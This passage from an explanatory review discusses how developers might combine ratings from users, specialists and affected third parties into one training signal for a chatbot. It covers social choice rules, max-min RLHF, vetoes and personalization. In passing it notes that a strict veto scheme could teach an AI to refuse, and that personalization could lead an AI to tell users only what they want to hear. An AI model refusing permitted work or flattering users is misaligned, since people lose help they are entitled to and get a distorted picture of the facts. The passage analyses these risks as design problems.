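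The panel also relies on users and reviewers understanding the questions in the same way. A user might take "satisfied" to mean that the code ran, and a reviewer that it was well written. The panel further relies on the users who leave ratings being typical. Only about 17 percent of the Alexa conversations received a rating, and Hong and colleagues found an explicit "dislike" in just 65 of 40,000 sessions. Paying a random sample of users to rate their conversations would reduce this problem, though people may behave differently when they know they will have to rate them.

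Finally, nobody has shown that a gap between users' and reviewers' ratings predicts anything a developer cares about. A test would need a measure that doesn't come from the raters, such as whether the AI's code still worked a month later. For personal advice, researchers could ask users some weeks later what they did and how it turned out, but those answers would come from the same people who rated the conversations.

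## How should several judgments become one training signal?

A developer who collects ratings from users and outside reviewers can learn that the two groups disagree about an AI's advice, but not which group the AI should satisfy. Better models of the raters can clarify the disagreement but can't resolve it. Because a chatbot has to give one response at a time, someone has to choose a rule for combining the judgments. Pooling all the labels is one such rule, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it doesn't yield society's preferences if the labels come from unrepresentative contractors.

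### Questions of fact and questions of value

When a disagreement has a right answer, gold labels can show the developer which raters deserve more weight. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that elections normally count every vote equally but that AI developers might reasonably give experienced evaluators more weight. If raters err independently, the best weight for one who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). A specialist who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and a user who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so it would take six such users, all in agreement, to outweigh the specialist.

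A developer can't rank raters by accuracy on a question of value. Someone who objects to a response because it would humiliate them hasn't made an error that a test could detect. The developer has to decide whose objections count and how much. Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting from everyone the system affects. If there are too many people to ask, the developer could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives.

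Questions often mix facts and values. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Both dates are accurate, but people differ over which one answers the question. A developer could ask historians to check the dates and ask a wider group which dates belong in the answer.

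### Three rules, three winners

Suppose a user asks for help writing an online post about a dispute with a neighbor. Users, lawyers and people who have been the subject of such posts score three drafts out of 10. The scores are invented.

| Response | Users | Specialists | Affected third parties | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Z | 10 | 3 | 4 | 5.7 | 3 |

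Choosing the response with the highest mean score selects X, and choosing the one with the highest minimum selects Y. If the developer removes any response with a score below 3 and then chooses the highest mean, the result is Z. The three rules select different responses from the same scores, so the developer would still have to choose a rule even if the scores were more accurate.

Each rule also makes an assumption about how one group's scores compare with another's. The mean assumes that a point represents the same amount of benefit or harm in every group. If a point from the third parties represented twice as much as a point from the others, X would fall to last place and Y and Z would tie. The mean does allow groups to use different starting points, since adding five points to all the third parties' scores would leave the order unchanged.

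That same change would make X the winner under the highest minimum, because this rule compares levels across groups and so assumes that a group giving a 4 is worse off than a group giving a 5. The cutoff assumes that a 3 marks the same level of acceptability for each group, unless the developer sets a separate cutoff for each. Taking the mean afterward still requires a point to be worth the same to every group. The result can also depend heavily on the cutoff chosen. Raising it from 3 to 4 would remove Z and leave only Y.

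Another option is to multiply the scores, a rule known as Nash welfare. Here it selects Y, with a product of 150 against 120 for Z and 72 for X. Doubling one group's scores would double all three products, so the groups don't need to use the same units. But zero has to have a definite meaning for each group.

Ordinary comparisons don't provide everything these rules need. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted average is the only way of combining groups' utilities that always gives the same ranking when different utilities would lead to the same choices. For example, adding five points to all the third parties' scores would not change any of their choices, but it would change which response has the highest minimum score. The result limits what developers can learn from comparisons, but it doesn't establish which rule is fair. A developer who wanted to protect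 the worst-off group could also ask raters whether each response is acceptable, which would help make the groups' scores comparable.

### Voting on the responses

If the developer knows only how each group ranks the drafts, no draft is an obvious winner. Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The Borda count, which pooled training follows, gives all three drafts the same score.

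Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, and such cycles are one of its oldest problems. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions: the collective ranking must be complete and consistent, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and not simply copy one person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to choose a rule openly, knowing what it gives up. In their example with 23 voters and three options, each option wins under a different well-known voting rule.

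"Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback" proposes several ways to combine raters' judgments. A panel could rank the responses to each prompt, and the developer could use a stated rule to combine the rankings before training the reward model. A model could instead predict how people with different characteristics would rate each response, and the developer could combine the predictions for a representative population. A simulated population could also vote each time a user sends a prompt. The simulations would only be as good as the models of individual raters, which so far have had trouble detecting personal tastes.

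*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses choosing among responses at random when there is a cycle. A "maximal lottery" sets the probabilities so that no other response, or mixture of responses, would be preferred to it on average. In the example, the lottery gives each draft a one-third chance. This avoids breaking the tie arbitrarily, but a third of users would receive X, which the third parties consider nearly the worst possible response.

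Raters may also exaggerate to pull the result toward their own view. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If the rater reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median is 6 either way. But a minority's ratings may have no effect on the median. In the table, using the median selects X, and would do so even if the third parties gave X a zero.

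A good voting rule can also fail when a reward model has to approximate it. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Luise Ge and colleagues for reward models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. Because the same weights have to fit every comparison, the trained model can score a response above one that every rater prefers. The proof constructs such a case, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

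### Training for the worst-off group

Learning rewards separately for each group, instead of pooling, reduced the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026). The developer still has to combine the separate rewards, and the best-known proposal is to train for whichever group is worst off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, choose the language model that maximizes

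lowest average reward of any group − β × drift from the starting model

The method first sorts raters into groups with a form of expectation-maximization, assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current language model and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward. The group with the lowest reward may change after each adjustment.

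Because the method compares averages over many prompts, it doesn't protect each group on every prompt. The third parties could still receive a response like X if they did well enough on other prompts.

The original experiments used older models. In one, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for two simulated groups. The 80 percent majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive and short ones. This was an easy test, because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

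A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the raters. When one group outnumbered the other by 10 to 1, an ordinary reward model predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained language models for three pairs of groups. This table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the second group's preferences, favored the trained model's response over the original model's:

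| Pair of groups | Pooled, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | Pooled, equal groups | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second pair | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third pair | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The other group did about as well under all three methods, with win rates of about 54 to 58 percent. However, the max-min models appear to have learned from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The second group gained 2 to 8 points over that column. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

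Max-min training is also sensitive to noise. In the table of drafts, if the third parties' score for Y were measured just over two points too low, Y's minimum would fall below Z's and Z would win. The same error would lower Y's mean by only 0.7. The problem is worst for small groups, because error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with a hundredth as much data as another has errors about ten times as large.

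Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Max-min training did not bring the two groups close to parity until the minority made up about 20 percent of the data. They propose sharing features across all raters, as personalized reward models do, but with one set of weights per group. These are the minority's average scores in two further simulations, where higher is better:

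| Minority share of data | Film reviews, max-min | Film reviews, shared features | Math answers, max-min | Math answers, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | .590 | .687 | .239 | .310 |
| 5% | .628 | .690 | .137 | .288 |
| 10% | .647 | .706 | .194 | .293 |
| 15% | – | – | .317 | .277 |
| 20% | .673 | .725 | .296 | .270 |

Sharing features helped at every minority size for film reviews, where the researchers had made both groups prefer short responses. For math answers, the groups shared only a preference for correct answers, which made up 20 percent of each group's score. Sharing still helped the smallest minorities, but it did slightly worse once the minority reached 15 percent. So sharing data is a good way to reduce noise when a group is very small, but the benefit is less clear when the group has enough data of its own.

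Max-min training also ignores how much other groups lose. A fourth draft with scores of 10, 10 and 4.9 would lose to Y, whose minimum is 5. A group that scored everything low would control the training, whether it was badly served or just used the scale harshly. A developer could respond by measuring each group's improvement over the starting model, or by giving the worst-off group extra weight instead of all the weight. *MPO* (2025) also objects that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

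### Vetoes

A cutoff lets any one group veto a response, much as the clinical OR rule counts a symptom if any informant reports it. This suits harms that should rule out a response even if it benefits other people. For example, a post that gives the neighbor's address to an angry crowd should be rejected even if the user is delighted with it.

A veto lets one group block responses for bad reasons. In the table, the specialists gave Z a 3 and Y a 5. They could veto Z and get Y instead by lowering their score for Z to 2. Developers can make this harder by allowing vetoes only on stated grounds, such as privacy or physical danger, and asking other raters to check that the grounds apply.

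Mistakes also add up as more groups receive a veto. If ten groups each wrongly rejected 5 percent of acceptable responses, independently of one another, together they would reject 40 percent. Requiring objections from two groups would reduce the loss to about 9 percent, but then the third parties could no longer block X, because no other group objects to it. Requiring several members of the same group to confirm a veto may be a better safeguard. The developer also needs a plan for prompts where every response fails, such as writing new responses, or the AI may learn to refuse.

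### How the handling of disagreement changes a trained model

These rules would matter little if trained models behaved the same way regardless. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that they don't. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who gave different ratings in roughly 85 percent of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

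| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −.242 |
| Average rating | −.229 |
| Majority vote | −.158 |
| One rater's rating | −.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging, which also hides disagreement, did about as well as keeping every rating, so the result supports using all the raters' judgments more than it supports preserving their differences. Requiring full agreement may have done badly simply because it left only about 260 responses to train on. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents people's values better.

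The choice of raters also mattered in this study, though less than the method of combining their ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's reduced toxicity by .035, while using every rating instead of the majority vote reduced it by .084. Raters within each demographic group also disagreed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .33 to .44, so a max-min rule that treated "women" or "conservatives" as one voter would hide much of that disagreement.

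### Prompts with more than one acceptable response

Choosing a single winning response can hide agreement among raters as well as disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants judged AI responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79 percent of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so picking one winner would discard a response that most raters accepted. For 41 percent of prompts, no single response had the most support, so the choice of winner would have been arbitrary.

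Chua and colleagues argue that the discarded responses often reflect legitimate local viewpoints. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical response, and two also accepted one that discussed national identity. But the 79 percent figure is weak evidence for the general claim. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had a second majority-accepted response. The sample is small, and the researchers didn't train a reward model, so the study doesn't show that training would eliminate these responses.

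A reward model could give both responses high scores, but reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often each response appears. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2. In the ideal solution described earlier, with β at 0.1, the higher-scoring response would appear 88 percent of the time. With β at 0.02, the lower-scoring response would appear only about once in 22,000 responses. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse".

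Keeping the language model closer to its starting point would preserve more variety. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest choosing several responses that together represent the raters and combining them into one answer. This works well for the date of Malaysia's independence, where a sentence can explain both years, but less well when someone needs a decision or when one of the popular answers is false.

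### Adapting the response to the user or setting

Some conflicts disappear if people can receive different responses. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse preferences. The third values a medium summary at 1 and a long or short one at 0. Pooled training narrowly favors the medium summary, which has an average value of 1, and max-min training would favor it too. Always giving a long or a short summary would raise the average to 1.33, but letting users choose would raise it to 3. The length of one person's summary doesn't harm anyone else, so there is little reason to give everyone the same length.

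Personalization can resolve conflicts between users, but it can't replace a rule that protects other people. In the dispute with the neighbor, adapting the response to the user would select Z, and the neighbor isn't there to object.

Personalization may lead an AI to tell users only what they like to hear. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe. Developers can reduce this risk by adapting tone, length and technical detail while keeping factual claims and safety limits the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues say that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Style and safety aren't always separable, though, because softening a warning can change how seriously someone takes it.

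Adapting to the setting requires less knowledge about the user. A hospital's chatbot could give more weight to clinicians' judgments, and a tool for comedy writers could allow jokes that would be out of place in a hospital. However, the organization that sets the rules may have different interests from its users, so users and third parties still need some protection.

Groups with very different values could build separate systems, which Conitzer and colleagues compare to a dinner party splitting up to eat at different restaurants. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals could come into conflict. Separate systems also aren't always possible, because a national government may need one system for everyone.
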